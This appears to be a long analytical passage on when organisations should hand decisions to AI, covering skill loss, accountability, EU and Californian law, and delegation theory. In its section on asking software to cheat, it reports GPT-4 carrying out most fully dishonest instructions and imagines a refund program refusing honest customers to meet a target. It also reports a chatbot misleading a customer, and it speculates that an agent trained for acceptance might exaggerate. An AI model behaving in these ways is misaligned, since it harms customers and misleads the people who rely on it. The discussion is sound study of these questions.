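Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a mathematical model of how skill loss could build up unnoticed. Cognitive debt in this model is the stock of work that people have produced with AI and couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone. Let k be a person's unaided ability, b their cognitive debt, a the share of their thinking that they hand to AI, and x the effort they put into practising without it. From one period to the next,

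new k = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

new b = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

People forget a share δ of their ability each period and regain some, ℓ(1 − a), by doing the work themselves. Their debt grows at a rate r because gaps in their knowledge make it harder to learn more or spot errors. Handing more thinking to AI adds new debt, d(a). Practice also reduces debt.

Suppose a team starts with an ability of 1 and no debt. Each year it forgets 4 per cent of its ability and its debt grows by 10 per cent, the rates in Meng's simulations. The team would keep its ability at 1 if it did all its own thinking, but it hands half to AI, which also adds 0.0125 of new debt a year. After ten years without extra practice, its ability is 0.83 and its debt is 0.20. If AI raises output by 35 per cent, the team produces 0.83 × 1.35 = 1.12, more than it did before AI, so its manager sees nothing wrong.

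Suppose the AI then becomes unreliable. It now raises output by only 17.5 per cent, and each unit of debt lowers output by one unit because the team can't correct the AI's mistakes. The team produces 0.83 × 1.175 − 0.20 = 0.78, while a team that had never used AI would still produce 1.

People in the model also judge the risk of AI failure by how often AI has failed before. If they start with an estimate of 30 per cent and lower it by a tenth after each year without a failure, it falls to about 10 per cent in ten years. As the estimate falls, they rely on AI more, which raises the real risk. Meng compares this with the economist Hyman Minsky's account of finance, in which calm years encourage people to borrow until a crisis becomes likely.

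After a failure, people who still have to produce as much as before may use even more AI instead of rebuilding their skills, which Meng calls a false-correction loop. The retailer with one clerk and 10,000 daily claims would be in this position. If its program started making mistakes, buying a second program to check the first would be much quicker than training 99 clerks.

The model shows that this spiral is possible, but much of the result comes from its assumptions. It assumes that debt grows faster than skills fade, but nobody has measured either rate for office work. Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system wouldn't necessarily become more confident after quiet years. The model also assumes that someone with no ability gets nothing from AI. That seems too strong for agents that can finish a job alone, though Meng argues that most of the results hold under a weaker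 assumption.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how skill and reliance on AI change together. In the model, people on one side of a boundary keep learning, while those on the other side delegate more and more and lose their skill. Better AI moves the boundary so that more people lose their skill, although it helps them for longer first. This suggests that a firm should keep people practising from early on, while delegation still looks harmless.

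### What the organisation stops learning

In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue that replacing people with machine learning may make an organisation short-sighted, so that it gets better at what works now but misses changes further ahead. People doing the same job tend to do it in different ways, and they form ideas about why some ways work. Organisations learn by noticing these differences and spreading the better methods. If one machine-learning system replaces all of these people, the organisation has fewer methods to compare and understands less about what causes what.

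At the refund desk, for instance, one of ten clerks might start phoning couriers about broken kettles and discover that a warehouse stacks them badly. The other nine can then use a finding they would never have made themselves. A program that applies the best method known to every claim doesn't try unusual approaches as that clerk did.

The retailer could restore this variety by having the program handle 1 per cent of claims differently at random and recording the results. This would probably teach the retailer more than ten clerks' accidental habits. But a program that varies only whether it pays or refuses a claim will never try phoning a courier, so somebody still has to think of things worth trying. The paper's argument is also theoretical, and measuring how much learning firms lose would require data from before and after they adopted such systems.

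### Competition and the cost of going back

Even a firm that knows it is losing skill may find it too expensive to return decisions to people. If a clerk costs £120 a day and decides 100 claims, each claim costs £1.20, while a rival's software might cost a few pence per claim. A retailer that returned 10,000 daily claims to people would spend £12,000 a day and answer its customers more slowly. If every retailer did this at once, none would fall behind the others, but no retailer can arrange this alone. Meng's model includes the same pressure, because it penalises workers who produce less than average, and each person's use of AI raises that average.

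*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument to society. It argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over more of this work, they need people less and have less reason to serve them. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses loses ground to those who don't. People could therefore lose most of their influence even if no AI system seizes power and nobody chooses that result.

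One objection is that competition also punishes firms that delegate carelessly. Within a year of its loss, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm. This discipline works best when failures are frequent. If a shared fault occurs only once in 20 years, a firm that saves money by keeping no backup staff could drive more careful rivals out of business long before the fault appears.

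Governments can also impose the same duty on every competitor, so that no firm loses by being careful. From July 2011, for example, the SEC required stockbrokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight broke this rule for more than a year before its loss and didn't discover the breach in its own reviews. Someone still has to check that firms follow a common rule.

Another objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could use AI to look after their interests. This is a strong point against the idea that losing work means losing control. But ownership and votes are formal authority. If owners and voters can't judge their AI advisers' advice, they are like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who approves whatever the subordinate recommends. Much then depends on whether the advisers' goals match those of the owners and voters.

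A delegation can also be hard to reverse without competition or lost skills. The Australian government had no rival in paying benefits, and its staff still knew how to review a case by hand. It kept Robodebt going because it had promised savings from the scheme and because some officials hid the legal advice that would have ended it.

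## Who answers for a decision made by an algorithm

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it doesn't automatically pass to the person or system that makes the decision. When Robodebt failed, the Australian government repaid the money and officials had to explain themselves to a public inquiry, even though software had calculated the debts without them.

Competence to make a decision, authority to make it and accountability for it can be separate. At a refund desk, a program may be the best judge of whether a claim is false, the clerk may have the right to refuse it, and the retailer has to pay if a court finds the refusal unlawful. The retailer can transfer the clerk's authority to software by changing its own rules, but it can't transfer its duty to the customer that way. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), which discusses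 software that advises employees and officials, similarly distinguishes responsibility for doing a task, which an organisation can delegate, from accountability that comes from the law or the organisation's own rules, which in most circumstances it can't.

### Must a person hold the authority?

Accountability is an argument for giving a person authority over a decision even if software would get it right more often. When an organisation makes a decision that binds other people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, somebody must be able to give reasons for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Software can't do this, so a person must have the authority to decide.

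The need for reasons is clearest when somebody has a lot to lose. If a firm tells a worker that it dismissed them for twelve late arrivals, the worker can show that the clock was wrong, but if it says only that a program gave them a low score, they have nothing to dispute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on the oversight of American government agencies, argues that outsiders can't hold an agency to account unless they understand why it made a decision and know which official or institution was responsible.

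But an organisation can give reasons for a procedure instead of for each case. If a city allocates school places by lottery, nobody can say why one child won and another lost, yet the city can explain why it chose a lottery and show that the draw was fair. A retailer could likewise justify its rule of paying small claims automatically, even if it has no separate reason for each payment. Somebody has to answer for the procedure, but that person doesn't have to decide every case.

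Software can now also give reasons for its decisions. A language model can write a clear paragraph on why it refused a claim, but it is harder to know whether the paragraph describes what led to the refusal, although people also give reasons that they thought of afterwards. A bigger problem is that a program can't bear consequences, since it has no money to pay a fine and no career to lose. Its owner can correct it, which may prevent the same mistake in future but doesn't compensate anyone for the last one.

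The organisation could bear the consequences instead, as it already does for its employees. If a delivery driver damages a customer's gate, the customer can claim from the firm, whether or not the driver could afford to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay the difference. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable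 care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including fees and interest.

This small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's misleading advice rather than a decision the chatbot had authority to make. Still, a firm that answers for its software's advice should probably answer for its software's decisions too.

A firm's liability deters mistakes only if enough people claim. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers at a cost of £500 each, and 20 of them recover their losses at a tribunal. The firm pays £10,000 for £500,000 of harm, and it may well decide that fixing the chatbot isn't worth the trouble. Paying compensation also doesn't reveal why the software went wrong, so someone inside the firm has to be able to find out and have the power to change the software.

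So accountability requires somebody who chose to delegate the decisions and can take them back, but that person doesn't have to approve every one.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) is about AI agents that write software better or faster than engineers can check. Gholinejad argues that an agent may predict the effects of a decision better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it, because the decision trades off costs, risks and obligations for which the project's owners must answer. People should therefore keep the same authority as agents improve, but exercising it should take less effort. They would make the final call on lasting decisions, such as what one team promises another about its data, and automatic checks would compare each of the agents' many changes with those decisions.

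Gholinejad marks the claim about authority as an opinion. The paper also presents OSTEON, Gholinejad's own system for working this way, but reports no measurements of its effects. Gholinejad seems right that being good at predicting doesn't entitle anyone to spend other people's money. But the owners may choose to delegate that decision. A saver can give an investment manager discretion over their savings because the manager is better at investing, and the project's owners could give an agent discretion for the same reason. Authority would then follow capability, with the consent of the people entitled to it.

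### Blame without control

Many organisations try to keep somebody accountable by having a person sign off what the software recommends. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that this person may take the blame when the system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

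One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had helped leave them unprepared.

The manager who has 48 seconds for each recommendation is in a similar position. If an approval ruins somebody, the record will show the manager's name, not that of the director who set the pace. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employees who use such software usually have no say in whether the organisation adopts it. The organisation expects them to decide faster and still holds them responsible for the results. Adensamer and colleagues consider this unfair unless the employees have the skill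 and knowledge to understand the system and question it.

Responsibility can also disappear between departments. Suppose the refund program wrongly refuses an honest customer. The vendor says the retailer supplied poor data, the data team says the manager set the threshold too low, the manager says a clerk approved the refusal, and the clerk says the program recommended it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Adensamer and colleagues call the corresponding gap inside an organisation a "responsibility vacuum". They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop guidelines and an online tool, Vera, to help organisations work out who is responsible for what when they introduce such software.

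In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that people mostly can't do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies could therefore make things worse by reassuring everyone that a flawed algorithm was safe to use, while shifting blame from the agency's leaders and the vendor to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it.

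Elish's and Green's objections are strong when a reviewer signs without the time, information or power to refuse, but much weaker when the reviewer has all three. Moving accountability to the director who designed the arrangement would often be fairer, since the director can slow the pace or hire more reviewers. But directors can become crumple zones too. If a vendor hides a fault from a director who answers for 10,000 decisions a day, the director has no more control over that fault than the reviewer does.

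### Asking software to cheat

Employees sometimes refuse dishonest instructions. An organisation may lose this protection when it gives their work to software, and its managers may also find such instructions easier to give. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In one experiment, 597 people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so the most profitable lie was to report a six every time. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let software report them.

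| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the software what number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the software | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Another 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

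People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Some who chose the goal "maximize profit" may not have thought through what it would involve, but a manager who sets a target for software may not either. If the manager tells a refund program to cut payouts by a fifth, and it does this by refusing honest customers, the manager can truthfully say they never asked for that. Köbis and colleagues cite a real rent-setting program that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, over an alleged price-fixing scheme.

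Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both software and human agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more. Other participants then acted as the human agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. A further experiment replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned some money and declared it, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. In this version, people asked machines for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

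In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die task, while human agents carried out 42 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The human agents often gave up their bonus to stay honest.

Warnings to the software helped. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, helped more than general reminders about fairness and integrity. Relying on such bans is awkward for an organisation, which would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and ban it separately.

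The stakes in these experiments were a few cents, and the models are now old. Park's results suggest that newer models may refuse more often, although nobody in those tests directly ordered a model to lie. If people remain more likely than software to refuse, a firm's willingness to pay compensation doesn't make up for the difference, because compensation comes after a harm that a clerk could have prevented by refusing to cheat the customer.

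### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right usually covers the refusal of a loan, but probably not the refusal of a £40 refund.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

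Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated unless a person is meaningfully involved in it. That person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a bank can't avoid the rules by paying someone to click "refuse" after every low score.

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether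 to make, carry out or end a contract.

If the CJEU had not treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision, the borrower would have had nobody to ask how it was calculated. The lender didn't know, and SCHUFA would have replied that it hadn't decided anything. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

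The ruling brings the law closer to the distinction between formal and real authority, because the court considered how much the score affects the outcome as well as who takes the final step. The court didn't set a numerical threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores almost certainly meets the test, but the answer is much less clear if it refuses 60 after its staff have looked at other evidence.

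Article 22 may change. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force in December 2026.

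### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so some systems could carry out decisions themselves and still comply if people can monitor them and intervene. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, however, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although law enforcement and border authorities are sometimes exempt.

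Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The oversight requirement partly meets Elish's objection, because an overseer with no authority or support wouldn't satisfy the law.

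It doesn't fully meet Green's. A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to resist it, and a regulator would have trouble telling whether the reviewer had resisted it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for effective oversight remain difficult to set and that testing for compliance will be complex. One possible test would be to plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

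None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm that installs a hiring program in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could therefore avoid these duties for years.

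### Workers and algorithms

People who find work through ride-hailing and delivery apps are among those who have worked under algorithmic management the longest. Software assigns their jobs, rates their performance and may close their accounts, which amounts to dismissal. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract, but still allows software to assign jobs.

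The directive also requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them and affect their working conditions. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a driver there generally can't rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private platform. The requirement for a human decision is also open to Green's criticism. An employee who closes 200 accounts a day on a program's recommendation satisfies the wording, but may have no more real authority than the clerk who approves every refund.

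California's privacy regulator addressed this problem more directly in rules it adopted in 2025, which businesses must follow by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A business can avoid the rules by having a person make the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

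Where California's rules apply, a business must tell people about the technology beforehand and usually let them opt out of it. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. A business can therefore automate its decisions and have a person review those that people dispute.

### Getting a decision reconsidered

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to get it reconsidered. It can keep people involved without having them review every decision, because the people affected, who know most about a possible mistake, choose which cases to send back.

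Suppose the refund program handles 10,000 claims a day and refuses 2,000, and one in ten of the refused customers objects. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to reconsider each case properly, the 200 objections take 4,000 minutes, or a day's work for ten clerks. At £120 per clerk, that costs £1,200, a tenth of what the retailer would pay to have clerks decide every claim. If 60 of the objections are justified, the retailer pays £20 for each mistake it corrects.

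The review limit still applies. A person sees 2 per cent of cases, and that share could rise sharply, because customers have little reason not to object when an AI assistant can write a convincing objection in a few seconds. If four in ten objected instead of one in ten, the retailer would need 40 clerks.

Government agencies already know that hearing everyone can take a lot of time and work. In Caputo's example, changing one number in the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments. Caputo calls the general problem the "capability-accountability trap": governments need expertise to deal with complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to understand, and the procedures meant to restore oversight add more complexity.

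An organisation could reduce objections by making them difficult, for example with long forms or short deadlines. This saves money without improving any decision. Under Robodebt, people similarly had to prove what they had earned. Even an easy process misses many mistakes, because some people don't realise that a decision was wrong or lack the time or confidence to dispute it. If 300 of the retailer's 2,000 refusals were wrong and only 60 of those customers objected, the other 240 would get nothing.

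The retailer could find some of them by checking whether successful objections stem from a shared fault, instead of just paying whoever complains. For example, if one objection shows that the program misread a courier's new code for "damaged in transit", the retailer can pay everyone whose refusal involved that code, much as the Australian government could cancel the Robodebt debts together.

Caputo suggests that AI could also make oversight easier, because courts, legislators and members of the public could use it to search huge records and find the assumptions behind a decision. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Under Caputo's proposal, each AI system an agency used in its decisions would have a file documenting its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system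 applied, the agency would have to follow a formal process, as it would to change the written rule. Courts would defer to an agency that had properly audited its AI for quality, fairness and accuracy.

One audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of auditing could grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But someone who wrongly lost their benefits would still need a way to have their own case reopened.

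## Rules for deciding which decisions to hand over

EU law reserves a few decisions for people, such as closing a delivery rider's account, but organisations may automate most others. The simplest way to decide which to automate is to compare what a human review would save with what it would cost. Managers can also consider how closely the software's objectives match their own. Broader frameworks from researchers and companies sometimes lead to opposite answers.

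### When a review pays for itself

Suppose software gets a case wrong with probability p₀, and a person's review lowers this to p₁. A mistake costs L and a review costs k. Without a review, the organisation loses p₀ × L on average. With one, it loses p₁ × L + k. A review is therefore worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > k

Suppose reviewing a refund claim costs a retailer £2 and lowers the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points, from 5 to 3 per cent. The review is worth its cost only if a mistake would lose the retailer more than £2 / 0.02 = £100. Reviewing a £40 kettle claim would save 80p on average, so the retailer should let the software decide it. Reviewing a £5,000 claim for a fitted kitchen would save £100 on average, so a clerk should look at it.

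How much a review reduces the chance of a mistake matters as much as the money at stake. If a claim comes with clear photographs and a courier's report, a review might lower that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, and the break-even loss rises to £1,000. If the photographs are blurred and a review lowers it by 10 percentage points, the break-even loss is £20, and even the kettle claim is worth a clerk's time. A flat limit, such as reviewing everything above £100, doesn't account for this difference.

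A high error rate doesn't by itself justify a review. The software may be wrong on 30 per cent of claims about missing parcels, but if clerks who read the same file do no better, the review achieves nothing. The retailer would gain more by spending the £2 on new evidence, such as a photograph from the courier.

If more claims pass the test than the clerks have time to read, the clerks should start with the claims where each minute of review saves the most.

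### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that money can make up for a mistake. If the organisation can undo part of the damage, L should include only the rest. If the retailer recovers nine-tenths of the money it wrongly pays to business customers, a mistaken £500 refund costs it £50. A review then saves £1 instead of £10, so it is no longer worth its £2 cost.

Some harm is permanent and hard to price, as when a hospital's software sends a dangerously ill patient home. The hospital may prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk and pay for whatever review is needed to stay below it. An organisation can also split a decision so that software handles only the reversible part. For example, software could suspend a suspicious account for a day, but only a person could delete it, because new evidence would come too late to undo a deletion.

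The rule also treats every claim as separate. No single £40 claim is worth reviewing, so nobody would read one, and a fault that affected thousands could go unnoticed. Suppose the retailer decides 10,000 such claims a day and a software update causes it to decide an extra 2 per cent of them wrongly. This costs 200 × £40 = £8,000 a day. If clerks read 50 claims at random, at a cost of £100, the chance that at least one was affected by the fault is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The retailer would save little on those 50 claims, but it might stop the fault on the first day. It therefore needs to review some claims at random even when they fall below the break-even loss.

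To apply the rule, the retailer has to estimate p₀ for each claim. It can use the software's own confidence only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on 99 per cent of the claims it is 99 per cent sure of. Suppose it is right on only 90 per cent of them. A clerk who caught every mistake would lower the chance of error by 10 percentage points, so the true break-even loss is £20. A retailer that relied on the software's confidence would expect a fall of 1 point and put the break-even loss at £200, so it would wrongly leave every claim between £20 and £200 to the software. The retailer can check calibration by grouping past claims by stated confidence and counting how many in each group the software got right.

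### When to delegate and when to ask for advice

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a boss should hand over a decision to a subordinate who knows more, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the boss's own uncertainty. Keeping the decision and using the subordinate only as an adviser can backfire. The result concerns human advisers, but a manager who doubts that software shares the firm's aims faces a similar choice.

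For example, a retailer has to decide how many kettles to order, and the right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The buyer knows the right number but always wants to order 100 more, because running out would be embarrassing. The harm from a wrong order grows with the square of the error.

If the buyer decides, the order is always 100 too high. If the manager asks for advice and plans to subtract 100, the buyer will add 200 to the right number, and the manager will learn to subtract more. Soon the manager can learn nothing from exact numbers. The manager can believe only a vaguer report, in this example whether the right number is below or above 300, and then orders 150 or 650, the middle of the reported range. When the right number is exactly 300, the buyer wants 400, which is equally far from both orders, so the buyer never gains by lying about the range.

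| Who decides | Average squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, without advice | 83,333 | 289 kettles |
| The manager, after advice | 30,833 | 176 kettles |
| The buyer | 10,000 | 100 kettles |

Here the manager should delegate unless the buyer wants at least 289 kettles too many, because the manager's own guess is typically wrong by 289. But if the manager already knows that the right number is between 450 and 550, a guess of 500 is typically wrong by only 29, so the manager shouldn't delegate to a buyer who wants 100 too many.

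Dessein also finds that a boss who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A subordinate who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever the boss will accept, even if the evidence supports something else.

The buyer's advice loses its value because the buyer exaggerates to get a bigger order. A program that simply reports its estimate doesn't do this, so the manager can subtract any known bias and use the corrected estimate. The main reason to delegate to such a program is to save the manager's time, as in the review rule. But if developers train an AI agent to get its recommendations accepted, it might learn to exaggerate as the buyer does.

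In Park's application of Dessein's condition to AI, delegation is efficient only when the AI's preferences are close enough to the manager's. A firm could test this on 100 past cases. The manager would decide each case with full information and plenty of time, and the firm would compare these careful decisions with the software's and with the manager's usual hurried ones. The software is close enough if its decisions are nearer to the careful ones than the hurried ones are. The firm needs to account for mistakes as well as differences in aims, and this comparison includes both.

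However, a small average bias can hide large errors. Suppose nine in ten ordering programs order the right number of kettles, one in ten orders 600 too many, and the manager can't tell which kind a vendor has supplied. The average bias is only 60, but the average squared error is 0.1 × 600² = 36,000, more than three times the buyer's. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) find in *Communication Breakdown* that when an expert's bias is uncertain, asking for advice can be better than delegating, contrary to Dessein's result. Firms rarely know an AI's bias precisely, so this case may be the more relevant one.

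People can also misjudge the gap between what an AI chooses and what they want. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment on this and models how such mistakes distort delegation. In the model, the loss from delegating grows with the square of the gap. If the gap is 3, the loss is 9, but a user who thinks the gap is 2 expects a loss of only 4. That user will delegate even if finding the right answer alone would take time and effort equivalent to a loss of 6.

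How closely an AI's values must match a person's also depends on how much the person hands over. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), it makes sense to let an AI make every decision that comes up only if its values are almost identical to the person's. For a particular set of decisions, though, a more capable AI with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a less capable one that is perfectly aligned.

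### Measured results, type of reasoning or written limits

In the essay that introduces the journal issue containing the debate on AI and strategy, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that firms will hand over decisions where they can measure performance, even if AI reasons more deeply elsewhere. They describe two ladders. The causal ladder ranks strategic tasks by the reasoning they require:

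| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if things continue as they are? | Forecasting sales to decide how many people to hire |
| 2 | What happens if we do this? | Finding out which customers buy more because of a discount coupon |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something we have never tried? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones |
| 4 | What new way of doing business would solve this problem? | Sam Walton creating Walmart |

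The delegation ladder ranks how much freedom a firm gives AI by comparing it to stages in a human strategist's career. On the lowest rung, the AI is like an analyst who gathers and summarises information. On the next, it is like an associate who proposes options, and above that, a unit manager who makes recurring decisions, such as adjusting prices when a competitor does, within a budget and fixed rules. On the top rung, it is like a chief executive and can commit the firm to a merger or a new market.

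Four conditions determine how much decision authority a firm can give an AI. The firm must be able to score the AI's decisions often and credibly, limit or reverse the damage from mistakes, define a good result, and assign responsibility for the outcome. Defining a good result is hard because people and software can both learn to improve a score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

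In principle, AI could perform a task from any level of the causal ladder at any rung of the delegation ladder. Csaszar and colleagues compare strategy with share trading, where firms quickly gave decisions to algorithms once an accepted measure showed that the algorithms did better. Firms did not require the algorithms to have a theory of the market. Csaszar and colleagues leave open whether AI will gain authority over strategy in the same way or only after it learns to reason about causes.

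Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024), in *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, instead break a decision into small parts and assign each part according to whether it needs deduction, induction or abduction. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction comes up with a plausible explanation for an observation. Once people trust it enough, software can take the deductive parts and, to some extent, the inductive ones, while people keep the abductive parts.

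Konsynski and colleagues illustrate this with a soldier and a horse delivering a fragile pot. The soldier carries the pot across a slippery river, but the horse carries it across a field of rocks and leads the way. Beside a ravine, the horse carries the pot and the soldier walks in front. Control can therefore shift between them several times on one journey, and whoever carries the pot doesn't always choose the path.

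This approach is useful for dividing up a decision, but the claim that people are better at abduction has become less convincing. Konsynski and colleagues use medical diagnosis as an example of abduction, and AI has since outperformed doctors at diagnosis in several tests.

Neither approach specifies what a particular AI agent may do. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes "delegation contracts" for this purpose. These are internal records, not legal agreements, that state what an agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must escalate a case, who is accountable for the agent and who can switch it off. In Holmström's example, an agent that handles billing questions may tell a customer whether an invoice has been paid, but it may not waive a fee and must escalate any message that mentions financial hardship.

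Holmström's main point is that "capability is not authority". An AI's success at one step is weak evidence about the next, even when both appear on the same screen. Firms can also grant authority without noticing, for example by putting a "send" button beside every reply the software drafts. Under a delegation contract, someone must approve each grant of authority, and approve it again after a new model, a policy change or an incident. Holmström says irreversible financial or legal actions need further testing and controls as well as a contract.

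### One supplier contract, two answers

Suppose the retailer has to choose a supplier of cardboard boxes. The contract is worth £60,000 a year, and the retailer can end it with a month's notice. The retailer signs about 300 similar contracts a year. One bid is 30 per cent below all the others.

The delegation ladder supports letting the retailer's AI agent sign. The retailer will know within weeks how many boxes arrive late or crushed. It can limit its loss to about a month's supply, define a good result as a low cost per usable box, and make the head of purchasing responsible. The agent could therefore act as a unit manager with a spending limit.

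Under Konsynski and colleagues' approach, software would check that each bid meets the specification, which is deduction, and estimate the chance of late deliveries, which is induction. A person would work out why one bid is so cheap, which is abduction. The supplier may have bought a better machine, or it may be close to bankruptcy and need cash.

The two approaches can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the retailer's policy is to give an exclusive ten-year contract to any supplier that meets five standards.

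| Part of the decision | Konsynski and colleagues | Delegation ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Checking bids against the specification | Software | Software |
| Estimating the chance of late deliveries | Software | Software |
| Deciding what to make of the very cheap bid | Person | Software, if its earlier choices of cheap bids turned out well |
| Applying the ten-year policy | Software, if people trust it enough | Person, because results come slowly and leaving is difficult |

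Konsynski and colleagues might also hesitate over the ten-year contract, since they accept that the trust needed can depend on how limited a decision is, but the disagreement over the cheap bid is harder to avoid.

The delegation ladder seems the better guide here because the retailer can check a record of results. But if only five of the 300 contracts involved an unusually cheap bid, the agent's success with the other 295 is little evidence that it can judge such bids. The retailer also never learns how the suppliers it rejected would have performed. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent sign ordinary contracts and to list unusually low prices in its delegation contract as a reason to escalate.

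### Changing authority as evidence arrives

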